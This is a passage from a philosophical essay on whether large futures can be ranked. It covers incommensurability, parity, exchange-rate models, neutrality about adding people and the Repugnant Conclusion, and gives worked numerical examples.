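The exchange is possible only because the worlds are infinite. Group D provides three happy people for every island in Duplicate Clement, but only one on every other island in Stormy. With finitely many islands, a group that provided one person on every other island would be too small to provide three for each.

Clement and Stormy also fit the small-improvement pattern. If one unhappy person in Clement becomes happy, the result is better than Clement by the Pareto principle, but Askell's proof still applies, so it is not better than Stormy. The same is true if a thousand people become happy, or a billion. Our poor grasp of large numbers cannot explain this, because the conclusion comes from a proof. Ignorance cannot explain it either, since Askell points out that the worlds would remain unranked even if we knew all the facts. She sets parity aside because the case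 lacks the usual features of parity, such as different evaluative considerations.

To restore the ranking, we would have to give up one of Askell's assumptions. Some philosophers think that a person could not have played just any role, since nobody could have been a hamster, for example. Askell replies that many exchanges would still be possible, and that the two pairs need only be alike in ethically relevant respects. Rejecting the Pareto principle and comparing regions of space is more attractive, but it makes the value of a world depend on where people are. Clement would be better than Stormy, because any large enough region of Clement contains more happiness than the matching region of Stormy. But we could also make a world worse by moving its happy people further apart, without changing how happy anyone is.

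James Cain's "sphere of suffering" shows how far such views can depart from what happens to people. Infinitely many immortal people are spread through space, and a sphere grows around a fixed point by a foot a year. People are happy until the sphere reaches them, and then they suffer forever. At any moment, only finitely many people are suffering and infinitely many are happy, but the sphere eventually reaches everyone. This world is wonderful if we add up happiness moment by moment, but terrible if we add it up person by person. The case is a strong reason to count by people, as the Pareto principle does.

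Others have reached similar results and drawn different lessons from them. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) proves that no complete ranking can satisfy both a strong Pareto principle and the requirement that rearranging people in the same way in two worlds must not change how the worlds compare. It keeps both principles and looks for rankings that leave no more pairs unranked than necessary. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) keeps the Pareto principle but allows infinite rearrangements to change a world's value. It assigns values using the hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large numbers, but this approach needs much more work before it could apply to a physically realistic universe.

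If our universe is infinite, M and S may each include infinitely many people on planets that nobody from Earth will ever reach. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, explain why this need not prevent us from comparing them. Almost every proposal for extending impartial, additive theories to infinite worlds accepts a principle they call Sum of Differences. For each person or place, we subtract the value there in the second outcome from the value there in the first, then add up the differences. If the sum is well defined and positive, the first outcome is better. For example, if the values are 0, 1, 1, then 1 forever in the first outcome and 1, 0, 0, then 1 forever in the second, the differences are −1, 1 and 1, then 0 forever, so the first outcome is better by 1.

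If M and S differ in only finitely many lives, everything else cancels out, and Askell's result gives us no reason to think they are incommensurable. The result would matter if choosing between M and S had infinite effects, which Tarsney and Wilkinson consider improbable but not impossible. Sum of Differences also needs a number for the value of each person's life or each place, and the numbers have to capture everything that matters. It doesn't determine how much a friendship is worth compared with a discovery, so it won't help someone who hesitates between M and S because they can't make that comparison.

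### Parity in the debate on longtermism

Longtermists have made little use of Chang's idea of parity. Ben Yeoh tries to change this in an October 2025 essay on the collection *Essays on Longtermism*, where he also draws on Temkin. According to Yeoh, none of the chapters cites Chang, and several assume that we can place all futures on a single scale. He suggests that a certain benefit today might be on a par with a tiny chance of an enormous benefit in the far future. If so, either choice would be rational, and people could commit to values such as justice or survival. He also suggests that preserving art might be on a par with increasing total welfare.

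Yeoh's essay gives longtermists a reason to take parity seriously, but it does not show that any two futures are on a par. His main example compares a sure thing with a gamble. Many people distrust tiny probabilities of vast payoffs even when both options involve the same good, such as lives saved, so their reluctance to gamble may have nothing to do with parity. He does not describe two definite futures and ask whether a small improvement to one would settle the comparison. Nor does he argue that, if it would not, the futures are on a par rather than incomparable, as Raz would say.

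He does answer the objection that apparent parity is only vagueness. He says that if more detail or precision does not resolve a comparison, we may be facing real parity. But more detail wouldn't resolve a borderline case of "better" either.

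## How incomparability between goods adds up over a whole future

Even if two worlds that differ only in Teresa's career are incommensurable, it doesn't follow that M and S are. To get from single lives to whole futures, we need to know how the value of a part is connected to the value of the whole, and what happens when many parts differ at once.

### Holding the background fixed

The most natural principle is separability, on which a background that both options share makes no difference to how they compare. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, define it for populations. Let X and Y be two populations, and let Z be everyone whose existence doesn't depend on which we choose, such as people who have already died. A view is separable if X and Z together are better than Y and Z together exactly when X is better than Y. Any view that assigns each person a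 value and adds up the values is separable, because Z adds the same amount to both sides.

The principle has to cover "at least as good as" to carry incommensurability from lives to worlds. If neither of Teresa's lives is at least as good as the other, and everyone else's life is the same in both worlds, then neither world is at least as good as the other. If the principle covered only "better than", the two worlds could still be equally good. Tarsney and colleagues accept a similar step in their argument against incommensurability. They think that if two lives are incommensurable for a person, so are two outcomes that differ only in which of those lives she leads.

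Some views are not separable. Average utilitarianism, for example, ranks populations by their average welfare. Let X be one person with a welfare of 5, and Y two people with a welfare of 4 each. X has the higher average. But if ten people with a welfare of 1 exist either way, the average is about 1.36 with X and 1.5 with Y, so Y is better.

Tarsney and Thomas prove that as the background population grows, average utilitarianism comes to agree with an additive view, on which each person contributes her welfare minus the background's average welfare. In the example, X contributes 4 and Y contributes 6. They argue that the real background is much larger than the present human population, since it includes past people and animals. Someone who rejects separability in principle may therefore have to accept many of its verdicts in practice. But the proof covers only pairs in which the additive view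 ranks one option above the other. If the additive view ranks neither higher, the proof doesn't establish how average utilitarianism compares them, so it can't be used to show that incommensurability between parts makes wholes incommensurable.

### Wholes worth more or less than their parts

G. E. Moore gave a different reason to doubt separability in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He held that a whole's value "bears no regular proportion" to the sum of the values of its parts. He thought that a beautiful object nobody sees has little value, and that consciousness by itself often has little too, since we are also conscious of dull things. But he thought consciousness of a beautiful object has great value. Philosophers call such wholes organic unities. Heathwood's *Organic Unities* (2013) collects other examples. An ugly patch of colour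 can make a painting more beautiful, and some philosophers think that a life whose days get steadily better is better than one whose days get steadily worse, even if the days add up to the same total.

Because of organic unities, we can't always tell whether wholes can be ranked from whether their parts can. Suppose that a village rich in friendship and a research station are incommensurable when we compare them alone. If a thousand such villages already exist and no research station does, adding the station may be better than adding another village, because it brings variety. We could then rank the resulting wholes even though we can't rank the parts. Now suppose that one novel is slightly better than another, but the lesser novel completes a trilogy. We can rank the novels, but a world with the better novel and a world with the finished trilogy may be incommensurable.

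Critics have tried to explain the examples without giving up addition. Variety prevents boredom, so perhaps it is only a means to other goods. Moore thought that taking pleasure in someone's suffering combines a good thing with a bad one, and that the whole is at least as bad as the suffering. Heathwood describes two ways to resist this. We could follow Kant and hold that happiness is good only in someone with a good will, so this pleasure isn't good. Or we could say that "being pleased" describes too little to be assigned a value until we add what the person is pleased about.

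How we divide a future into parts also matters. Brown (2020) argues in *The Significance of Value Additivity* that whether value is additive matters only where, roughly, both the parts and the wholes can exist independently. A village on a distant planet could exist without the rest of its civilization, but a friendship could not exist without the friends. It therefore seems safer to add up lives or societies, and to use friendship and discovery as measures of what those lives or societies contain.

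Moore also held that a part keeps its own value when it joins a whole, so we can list whatever the whole adds as a further good. M might score well on friendship and variety, and S on discovery and on improvement from one century to the next. Organic unities then make the list of goods in a future longer, but we can still weigh them.

### Two hesitations can make a clear gain

Comparing futures one change at a time, as separability allows, is not enough when they differ in many parts. Imagine a world where Ann is a lawyer and Ben is a musician, and suppose the two careers are incommensurable for each of them. If Ann becomes a musician, the new world is incommensurable with the first. If Ben then becomes a lawyer, the third world is incommensurable with the second. But the first and third worlds both contain one lawyer and one musician, so they are equally good if it doesn't matter who has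 which career.

Such steps can also lead to something better. In *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2023), Harvey Lederman describes Mira, who owns five marbles and five matchsticks and loves both for different reasons. She would happily give up a matchstick for a hundred marbles. But if someone offers her four matchsticks for two marbles, she neither prefers the trade nor prefers to keep what she has, and adding a fifth matchstick to the offer doesn't change that. She is equally stuck over an offer of four marbles for two matchsticks. Yet if she made both trades, she would end up with two more of each, which she would clearly prefer.

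So to compare M with S, we have to add up the goods in each first, rather than compare their parts and count how many of the comparisons are hard.

### A range of exchange rates

A model from the economics of incomplete preferences does this by replacing the single exchange rate between two goods with a set of acceptable rates, or weights. One option is better than another only if it scores higher at every rate in the set. Mira is stuck over five matchsticks for two marbles, so at some rates in her set a marble is worth more than two and a half matchsticks. She is also stuck over four marbles for two matchsticks, so at other rates a marble is worth less than half a matchstick.

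The model grew out of work on choice under uncertainty. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard theory that does not assume people can compare every two options. Aumann (1964) corrected one of its theorems, which was false as stated but holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, then showed that, for a broad class of prizes, a set of utility functions can represent any preferences that satisfy the standard axioms apart from completeness. A person with such preferences finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility.

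The model doesn't fit every view about value. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* shows that a representation of this kind requires a continuity axiom. That axiom rules out Griffin's trumping, which no finite exchange rate could represent. Lederman objects to how the model treats gambles. But adding up value across people does not require each person's ranking to be complete. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi used axioms about choice under uncertainty to derive a way of combining individuals' preferences into a social ranking. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) proves a version of his theorem that allows incomplete values and infinite populations.

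We can apply the model to M and S by inventing some units. Let M contain 100 units of friendship and 60 of discovery, and S 60 units of friendship and 100 of discovery. Suppose that a unit of friendship is worth between 0.5 and 2 units of discovery, and that every rate in this range is acceptable. We can then measure the totals in units of discovery:

| Value of a unit of friendship | M | S | M minus S |
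|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 130 | −20 |
| 1 | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| 2 | 260 | 220 | +40 |

Future S is better at some acceptable rates and future M at others, so the two are incommensurable. M would need more than 20 extra units of discovery to be better than S at every acceptable rate. Adding one unit would make M better than it was, but not better than S, which is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. On the vagueness view, each acceptable rate is a sharpening of "better", meaning one way of making the word precise, so it is indeterminate which future is better.

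If we multiply all the quantities by a million, M needs more than 20 million extra units of discovery to be better than S. This is still a third of the discovery M already contains, and the two futures are still equally good if the goods trade one for one. Scaling up M and S in the same proportions never makes them commensurable, but it does mean that larger improvements can fail to settle the comparison. This could explain why a gain that would transform any single village might not make M better than S.

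The model does not show that the futures are in fact incommensurable, because that depends on whether the break-even rate lies within the acceptable range. If S had 160 units of discovery instead of 100, the break-even rate would be 2.5 units of discovery per unit of friendship, and S would be better at every acceptable rate.

In her chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Katie Steele shows how a clear advantage in one part can survive or disappear in the whole. In her example, a policymaker who gives equal weight to two generations must choose between developing geoengineering and doing nothing about climate change. For the current generation, doing nothing scores 0 and geoengineering −100. For the next, doing nothing scores −50, while geoengineering scores −500 on one acceptable evaluation and 40 on the other. Doing nothing averages −25 and geoengineering averages −300 or −30, so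 doing nothing is better on both evaluations. If we raise the 40 to 60, geoengineering averages −300 or −20, and neither policy is better overall. Steele says incommensurability in one part can "swamp" a clear preference in another. Broome calls this kind of absorption "greediness."

### A million small swaps

Wherever M and S differ, M has more friendship and S has more discovery. Other pairs of futures differ in ways that partly cancel out. For example, we could start with some future and, in a million places, swap one unit of one good for one unit of the other, tossing a coin each time to decide which good to add.

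We could try to compare the old and new futures swap by swap. A swap that adds friendship has a value between −0.5 and +1, so the new future needs more than half a unit of extra discovery to make up for it at every rate. A swap that adds discovery has a value between −1 and +0.5, so the new future needs more than one extra unit. That averages three quarters of a unit per swap, so the million swaps seem to require about 750,000 units.

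That figure is far too high if one exchange rate applies to every swap. A swap that adds a unit of friendship then exactly cancels one that takes a unit away, so only the surplus of swaps in one direction matters. In a million fair coin tosses, the numbers of heads and tails usually differ by 1,000 or less. Each surplus swap requires half a unit or a whole unit of discovery as compensation, depending on its direction. So the new future typically needs 1,000 units of compensation or less, and about 600 on average.

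Even a modest systematic difference in which good the swaps add matters far more than a huge number of random swaps. If all million swaps add friendship, the new future needs more than 500,000 extra units of discovery. If 60% do, they outnumber the rest by 200,000, and the new future needs more than 100,000 extra units.

In an example from Steele, the cancelling happens between two people. Pablo and Penelope are twins who get the same welfare from the same things. One box gives Pablo an opera ticket and Penelope a ticket to a sports game. The other box swaps the tickets and adds a dollar for each twin. The tickets are incommensurable, and a dollar doesn't change that, so neither box is better for either twin. Yet the second box is better overall, because it provides the same two tickets plus two dollars.

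Steele argues that even if neither box is worse for Pablo and neither is worse for Penelope, it doesn't follow that we may choose either. Reasoning that way would mean deferring to the attitudes we would have if we cared about only one of the twins, and such a "one-track-minded self" has no authority over someone who cares about both. Her argument seems right, and it applies to futures too. Being unable to rank two futures by what happens in any particular village or century gives us little reason to conclude that we can't rank them overall.

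### Does one rate apply everywhere?

The cancelling depends on using the same rate for every swap. The vagueness view makes this natural, since a sharpening of "better" would presumably fix one rate for friendship and discovery wherever they occur. A believer in incommensurability might reply that friendships in a fishing village and in a monastery are different goods, and that how we weigh one against discovery doesn't commit us to weighing the other the same way. If every swap has an independent rate, and any combination of rates between 0.5 and 2 is acceptable, the swaps no longer cancel. One acceptable combination gives every swap its lowest possible value, so the new future again needs about 750,000 extra units of discovery. This figure grows in proportion to the number of swaps, even if their directions are random.

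Full independence is hard to accept. Suppose two people are otherwise exactly alike, and one gains a friendship and loses a discovery while the other does the reverse. If their rates were independent, the futures before and after the swaps would be incommensurable, even though they would contain the same lives, lived by different people. As in the case of Ann and Ben, most people would call the two futures equally good.

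But no two real friendships are exactly alike, so the truth may lie between one rate for everything and one for every swap. The table divides the million swaps equally among different kinds of friendship. Each kind has its own rate against discovery, which can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 2 whatever the others are:

| Kinds of friendship with independent rates | Average extra discovery needed |
|---|---|
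| 1 | about 600 |
| 100 | about 6,000 |
| 10,000 | about 60,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 750,000 |

With a hundred independent kinds of friendship, the figure is ten times larger, because only swaps within a kind cancel. Dividing goods into more kinds that need separate weighing therefore makes large futures harder to rank. Pluralists sometimes overlook this effect when they add to the list of goods.

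### Goods without any exchange rate

The range of rates could also be unlimited. To simplify a proof, Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, temporarily assumes that one bundle of goods is at least as good as another only if it contains at least as much of every good. He says this is implausible for many applications.

Suppose we can rank two futures exactly when one has more of every good. Suppose also that there are *d* goods, and that two random futures are equally likely to have more of each good, independently of the other goods and with no ties. The first future has more of every good with probability 2⁻ᵈ, and so does the second, so we can rank the pair with probability 2¹⁻ᵈ. This is 50% for two goods, 25% for three and 0.2% for ten. The size of the futures doesn't affect this probability, so two villages would be as hard to rank as two galactic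 civilizations.

The problem is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Peace and prosperity tend to increase friendship, art and discovery together, so a future with more of one good will often have more of the others. Even a wide range of rates also lets us rank many more pairs of futures than having no rate. If the differences in two goods are independent and follow the same bell curve, we can rank about 80% of pairs when a unit of one is worth between 0.5 and 2 units of the other, compared with 50% when there is no rate. If the range is only 0.9 to 1.1, we can rank about 97%.

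Someone who rejects all exchange rates also has to accept some strange verdicts. For example, a future with 101 units of friendship and no discovery would not be worse than M, which has 100 units of friendship and 60 of discovery, because it has one more unit of friendship. Most people would give up that one unit for 60 units of discovery. Anyone who would make that trade has accepted a limit on the exchange rate, even if it is a loose one.

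### Which comparisons survive

Whether incommensurability grows with the size of a future thus depends on whether the futures differ systematically in their make-up, how many goods need separate rates, and how wide the range of acceptable rates is. M and S differ systematically, so if their break-even rate lies within that range, the improvement needed to settle the comparison grows as fast as the futures do.

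Two versions of S that differ because different scientists happened to be born are more like the random swaps. Suppose they differ by a hundred trillion swaps, as many as there are lives in M. With one shared rate, adding 20 million units of discovery to the second version, or one for every five million swaps, would make it better about 98% of the time. Adding a thousand would rarely be enough.

Many futures can still be ranked against M and S even though friendship and discovery are incommensurable. For example, a smaller future might have 10 units of friendship and 10 of discovery. If a unit of friendship is worth half a unit of discovery, this future is worth 15, while M is worth 110 and S is worth 130. If a unit of friendship is worth two units of discovery, the smaller future is worth 30, while M is worth 260 and S is worth 220. It also ranks below both at every rate in between, and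 multiplying all the quantities by a million doesn't change the ranking. It would rank below both even if there were no exchange rates, because it has less of each good.

A future can rank below M even if it is better in one way. One with 110 units of friendship and 10 of discovery has more friendship than M, but M is better overall whenever a unit of friendship is worth from 0.5 to 2 units of discovery. This future is incommensurable with S, because S is better when a unit of friendship is worth 0.5 units of discovery and worse when it is worth 2.

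## Futures with different numbers of people

M and S differ in size as well as in friendship and discovery. Someone who counts only total welfare will rank S higher, because it contains many more lives. But many people doubt that extra lives make a future better. If they are right, M and S might be incommensurable even if welfare were the only good.

### Why adding people seems neutral

Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, asks what a society gains by making its roads safer. Some people live longer, which is good for them. Many of them will also have children who would otherwise never have existed, and those children will have children too. Eventually the descendants' welfare will far exceed what the original people gained. Yet hardly anyone counts it, and Broome knows of no economist who includes it when valuing road safety. The strain that more people would put on the world's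 resources does not seem to justify leaving it out, since existing people use resources too and we still work hard to keep them alive.

Broome traces our attitude to the idea, in the philosopher Jan Narveson's words, that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality and treats it as a claim about how good the world is, namely that adding a person whose existence affects nobody else makes the world neither better nor worse. But nearly everyone thinks that adding a life full of suffering makes the world worse, and some people think that adding an extremely good life makes it better. The intuition therefore applies only to the levels of welfare in between, which form the neutral range.

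"Neutral" cannot mean "equally good" if adding a person is neutral at more than one level of welfare. Suppose a world contains only Adam and Eve, and we could add Cain with a welfare of either 1 or 3. If both additions left the world exactly as good as before, the two worlds with Cain would be equally good. But the world where his welfare is 3 is better, since it is better for him and the same for everyone else. So either only one level is neutral, and every life above it makes the world better, or there is a range of neutral levels, and adding a life within it produces a world incommensurable with the original.

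This has the same form as the small-improvement argument, but the improvement to Cain's life doesn't have to be small, and nobody has to weigh friendship against discovery. The doubtful premise is that adding Cain at either level makes the world neither better nor worse. Someone who measures value by total welfare will reject that premise.

### How neutrality swallows losses and gains

Broome's main objection is that a neutral range absorbs changes that ought to count. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, who defends the range, illustrates the objection with worlds like these:

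| World | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couple | 3 | 4 | – |
| Unequal family | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Equal family | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose levels 1 and 3 are both in the neutral range. Unequal family is then not worse than Couple, because it only adds Cain. Equal family is better than Unequal family, because Cain gains more than Eve loses and everyone ends up equal. So Equal family is not worse than Couple, since otherwise Unequal family would be worse than Couple too. But moving from Couple to Equal family makes Eve worse off and adds Cain at a neutral level. A bad change and a neutral one should add up to a bad change, and here they don't. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy".

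We can measure the greediness with what Rabinowicz calls neutral-range utilitarianism. We pick a level in the neutral range, subtract it from each person's welfare and add up the results. One population is better than another only if its total is higher for every level in the range. The neutral levels work like a set of exchange rates.

Let the neutral range run from 0 to 10, and suppose that a policy adds 1,000 people at level 5. The table shows what the policy is worth at three neutral levels, alone and in combination with a change of 3,000 units in the welfare of existing people:

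| Neutral level | 1,000 new people | With a loss of 3,000 | With a gain of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5,000 | +2,000 | +8,000 |
| 5 | 0 | −3,000 | +3,000 |
| 10 | −5,000 | −8,000 | −2,000 |

The loss alone would make the world worse at every neutral level. If the policy also adds 1,000 people, its total ranges from −8,000 to +2,000 depending on the neutral level, so the policy no longer makes the world worse. Likewise, the gain is no longer an improvement when it is combined with adding those people. Preventing 1,000 such people from ever existing would have the same effect on these losses and gains.

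Broome thinks this greediness ruins the intuition of neutrality for practical purposes. He expects global warming to cause hundreds of thousands of extra deaths a year, starting a few decades after he was writing and continuing for centuries. It will also change the number of people who ever live, because its victims would have had descendants and because mass migration affects how many children people have. Changes in population tend to persist, so this change will probably be large. If it is neutral and greedy, the killing and the population change together will probably be neutral too, and global warming will turn out not to be bad. The same reasoning applies to taxes, schools and anything else that affects how many children people have.

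Broome calls this absurd, gives up the neutral range, and concludes that there can be at most one neutral level. But then extra lives almost always make the world better or worse, so we don't know whether global warming is bad until we know how it changes the population and how to value that change. He suggests that part of the intuition may still hold as a claim about our duties. A couple might do nothing wrong by remaining childless, even if having a child would have made the world better.

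A neutral range doesn't make it harder to rank two populations of the same size, because we subtract the same total from both whichever neutral level we choose. William MacAskill has suggested that on the intuition of neutrality it doesn't matter whether a happy person or a different, happier person comes into existence. Katie Steele, in *Longtermism and Neutrality about More Lives* (in Campbell and Torpman's *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations*, 2023), replies that this doesn't follow, because those who accept neutrality can say, and usually do, that the world with the happier person is better.

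### Survival and extinction

Suppose the neutral range runs from 0 to 10, and humanity can either die out soon or survive, which would add another trillion lives. If everyone in that future lives at level 5, their lives are worth between −5 trillion and +5 trillion in total, and survival is neither better nor worse than extinction. If they live at level 12, the total is between 2 trillion and 12 trillion, and survival is better. Even a million lives at level 12 would be enough to make survival better, but no number of lives at level 5 would be.

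Extinction would also be terrible for people who are alive when it happens. Suppose each of 8 billion people would lose 50 units of welfare, or 400 billion in total. If future people live at level 5, preventing extinction is then worth between −4.6 trillion and +5.4 trillion, so it is still not better than letting everyone die. If future people live at level 9.9, their lives are worth between −0.1 trillion and +9.9 trillion, and adding the 400 billion makes survival better. Whether survival is better therefore depends heavily on how close future lives come to the top of the range.

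Some critics of longtermism appeal to neutrality to dismiss its concern with extinction. The philosopher Kieran Setiya has argued that if neutrality is right, small risks of extinction don't swamp our other reasons. Steele thinks this underestimates how greedy neutrality is. She compares a modest benefit to people who will exist anyway with a small chance of bringing a vast number of good lives into existence. Judged by total welfare, the chance is better if there are enough lives. Under neutrality, neither option need be better, so we may have no welfare-based reason either to sacrifice the present benefit or to keep it. A critic who thinks present people should come first needs a stronger view than neutrality.

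In Steele's main version of neutrality, the range has no upper limit, because she thinks many defenders of neutrality believe no life is good enough to make the world better just by being added to it. On this version, any increase in the number of happy people can prevent a benefit to those who would exist anyway from making the world better. For example, a medical breakthrough that makes everyone healthier and leads to more happy people would not count as an improvement. The total view does better here, since it counts both effects as good.

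Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Neutrality partly supports this view, because it implies that the war that kills everyone is not worse than the war that leaves survivors, if they differ only in the extra happy lives. But Steele points out that neutrality may also imply that the war that kills everyone is not worse than peace. The many extra people who would live in peacetime can prevent the harm to the war's victims from making the war worse than peace.

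A defender of neutrality could lower the top of the range, so that good lives make the world better and fewer gains disappear. But this brings back the reasoning that neutrality was supposed to block. If the range ends at 10, a trillion lives at level 12 are worth at least 2 trillion, and they outweigh any smaller loss to present people. Steele says she aims to shift the argument to facts about the choices we face. Trying to prevent extinction directly might fail, or might make a lasting tyranny more likely. Building better institutions might help the people who will exist anyway and modestly increase the number of future lives. If so, even someone who ranks futures by total welfare might prefer building institutions.

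Neutrality also affects the comparison of M and S. If everyone in both futures lives at level 5, S scores far higher than M when the neutral level is 0 and far lower when it is 10, so neither is better, however similar their cultures are. If everyone in both lives at level 12, S is better in terms of welfare at every neutral level, but someone who also values friendship may still hesitate to call it better overall.

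### Is greedy neutrality a mistake?

Rabinowicz thinks that Broome's objection relies on an ambiguity. A change could be neutral in the sense that it leaves the value of the world exactly as it was, in which case adding it to a bad change should give a bad result. Or it could be neutral only in the sense that it makes the world neither better nor worse. Adding Cain is neutral in this weaker sense, which doesn't rule out greediness. Johann Frick, who also defends neutrality, has accepted greediness too. According to Steele, he argues that neutrality is compatible with having reasons to prevent extinction.

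The distinction is sound, but Rabinowicz's weaker sense of neutrality doesn't let us ignore population when we judge road safety or climate policy, which was part of what attracted Broome to neutrality. Rabinowicz replies that Broome's own theory doesn't let us do this either. Broome believes there is one neutral level but thinks it is vague where that level lies. If it could lie anywhere from 0 to 10, then it is indeterminate whether our policy with a loss of 3,000 makes the world worse. Broome admits that vagueness is as greedy as incommensurability, but says this matters less because he doesn't offer vagueness as an account of neutrality. The difference is slight, though, for anyone deciding whether to adopt the policy.

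Broome also asks why adding people should produce incommensurability. In typical examples, such as Sartre's pupil choosing between his mother and the Free French, two different values conflict. Adding Cain to the world only gives us more of whatever makes people valuable. Rabinowicz answers with his account of value in terms of fitting attitudes. One person may reasonably welcome new lives above level 2, another only those above level 8. If both preferences are permissible, neither the world with an added life at level 5 nor the world without it is better, and we don't need conflicting values to explain this. Broome finds it implausible that morality permits opposite preferences as taste does. Rabinowicz thinks it dogmatic to suppose that only one ranking of populations is permissible.

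In *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, Qizilbash argues instead that neutrality is rough equality. On his view, adding a person with a merely satisfactory life is on a par with not adding her, while adding a flourishing person makes the world better. If two things are roughly equal, any significant improvement to one should make it better than the other. Broome objects that this would make the neutral range narrow, while most people think it is wide. Qizilbash replies that many quite different lives may count as merely satisfactory, so the range could be wide in the ordinary sense. He also considers a variant in which adding a person makes the world better only if her life is more than flourishing.

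A narrow range would be less greedy. If it ran only from 4 to 6, our 1,000 new people at level 5 would be worth between −1,000 and +1,000, and a loss of 3,000 would still make the policy bad. But 10,000 new people would be worth between −10,000 and +10,000, and the same loss would no longer make the policy bad. So a narrower range doesn't help much with global warming or the settlement of space, where the number of new people can be enormous.

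Greediness also has a consequence that is harder to accept than Eve's small loss. Thornley observes in *Neutral-Set Views and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* that wherever we put the neutral range, it will include some lives with nothing bad in them or some with nothing good. In our example, lives at level 5 might consist entirely of mild happiness. Suppose one world has a billion people at level 100, and another has a billion at level −100. If we add 50 billion of these mildly happy people to the first world, its total at a neutral level of 10 falls to −160 billion, while the miserable world's total is −110 billion. The world with only happy people is therefore not better than the world with only miserable people. Rabinowicz's distinction between two senses of "neutral" does little to make that acceptable.

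A related difficulty arises when we compare different groups of people we could add. With our range from 0 to 10, adding ten miserable people at level −5 is worth between −150 and −50, while adding a thousand people with slightly good lives, at level 1, is worth between −9,000 and +1,000. So adding the ten miserable people is not worse than adding the thousand. Rabinowicz acknowledges that this may seem implausible. As an alternative, he suggests that there may be a range of lives that are neither better nor worse for the people living them than never existing. If the neutral range includes only those lives, every life worth living makes the world better and every bad life makes it worse. This removes the difficulty but gives up much of Narveson's slogan, because making happy people would then be good.

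Thornley's own proposal gives the happiness and suffering within each life a range of acceptable weights. For example, happiness might have a weight anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, with suffering taking the rest. A life with 10 units of happiness and 8 of suffering is then worth between −0.8 and +2.8, so adding it makes the world neither better nor worse. Adding many such lives can still stop a loss from making the world worse or a gain from making it better. But adding purely happy lives always makes the world better, so it can never cancel a gain. The proposal also allows two populations of the same size to be incommensurable, which a neutral range by itself does not. Anyone who thinks a turbulent life and a placid one are hard to rank will count this in the proposal's favour.

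### The Repugnant Conclusion

If total welfare is what matters, enough people whose lives are barely worth living are better than ten billion wonderful lives. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion, and most philosophers find it hard to accept. *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle* (Arrhenius and Stefánsson 2024) formulates it roughly as the claim that, for any population whose members all have very high welfare, there is a better one whose members all have very low positive welfare, other things being equal.

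Rejecting total welfare may not be enough to avoid the conclusion, because Parfit also discussed an argument for it that doesn't assume total welfare. He called it the Continuum Argument. It starts with 10 billion people at welfare level 100. Each later population has ten times as many people as the one before, at a welfare level one lower, down to level 1. If each population is better than the one before, transitivity implies that the last is better than the first.

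The argument relies on a principle that Arrhenius and Stefánsson call Quantity: for any number of people at a positive level of welfare, some larger number at a slightly lower level is better. If betterness is transitive, and a finite number of these small steps leads from very good lives to lives barely worth living, the Repugnant Conclusion follows. Anyone who accepts both assumptions but wants to avoid the conclusion has to reject Quantity.

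Parfit denied it by suggesting that neighbouring populations in the sequence are imprecisely equally good. That relation isn't transitive, so the last population can still be worse than the first. Chang thinks more people could accept a reply based on parity. According to Qizilbash, she argues that as lives get worse along the sequence, a difference in kind eventually appears, perhaps because people can no longer realise certain values. From that point, a larger population is only on a par with a smaller one whose members live slightly better lives.

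Parity between a population at level 40 and one ten times as large at level 39 is not enough to block the argument. If a population a hundred times as large would be better, we could use a hundredfold increase at that step instead. So at some step the incommensurability must be persistent, meaning that it remains however many people we add at the lower level. Toby Handfield and Rabinowicz drew attention in 2018 to how strong a form of incommensurability such arguments require. The small-improvement argument supports only a much weaker claim. It needs just one raise that doesn't settle the choice to show that a lawyer's career and a clarinettist's are not equally good, and a larger raise may still settle it.

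A neutral range does produce persistence. Thornley gives an example with a neutral range from 0 to 4, comparing a single life at level 4.01 with a population of lives at level 3.99. Two lives at 3.99 contain nearly twice as much welfare as the single life, but at a neutral level of 4 they are worth −0.02, while the single life is worth 0.01. A million lives at 3.99 would be worth −10,000. Adding more lives at 3.99 never makes that population better, and at a neutral level of 4 it makes it worse.

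This break falls in an awkward place. Thornley shows that we can build the sequence out of lives that contain only happiness, each with slightly less than the last. If the neutral range includes some of those lives, there may be no number of lives with one second of happiness that is better than a single life with, say, two seconds. If the range includes none of them, the same problem arises with lives that contain only suffering. His own theory avoids this because it always gives happiness a positive weight, but then the slide continues, and enough people with a little happiness and no suffering are better than any population of wonderful lives. Parfit described two kinds of life that are barely worth living, one whose ecstasies just outweigh its agonies and one that contains only feeble pleasures, such as potatoes and Muzak. Thornley's theory can stop the slide for lives of the first kind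 but not the second.

### Almost better

Many people feel that each population in the sequence is better than the one before it, and anyone who blocks the argument should explain why they feel this. Arrhenius and Stefánsson report that Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz suggested in 2022 that incommensurability comes in degrees. On this view, one population is almost better than another if nearly all permissible preferences favour it, and we mistake being almost better for being better.

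With our neutral range of 0 to 10, one population might be at level 10 and another, ten times as large, at level 9.9. The larger population scores higher at every neutral level below about 9.89, which is about 99% of the range. If it were a million times as large, it would score higher at every neutral level below about 9.9, which is still only about 99% of the range. The larger population is almost better whichever size we choose, but no increase in size makes it simply better.

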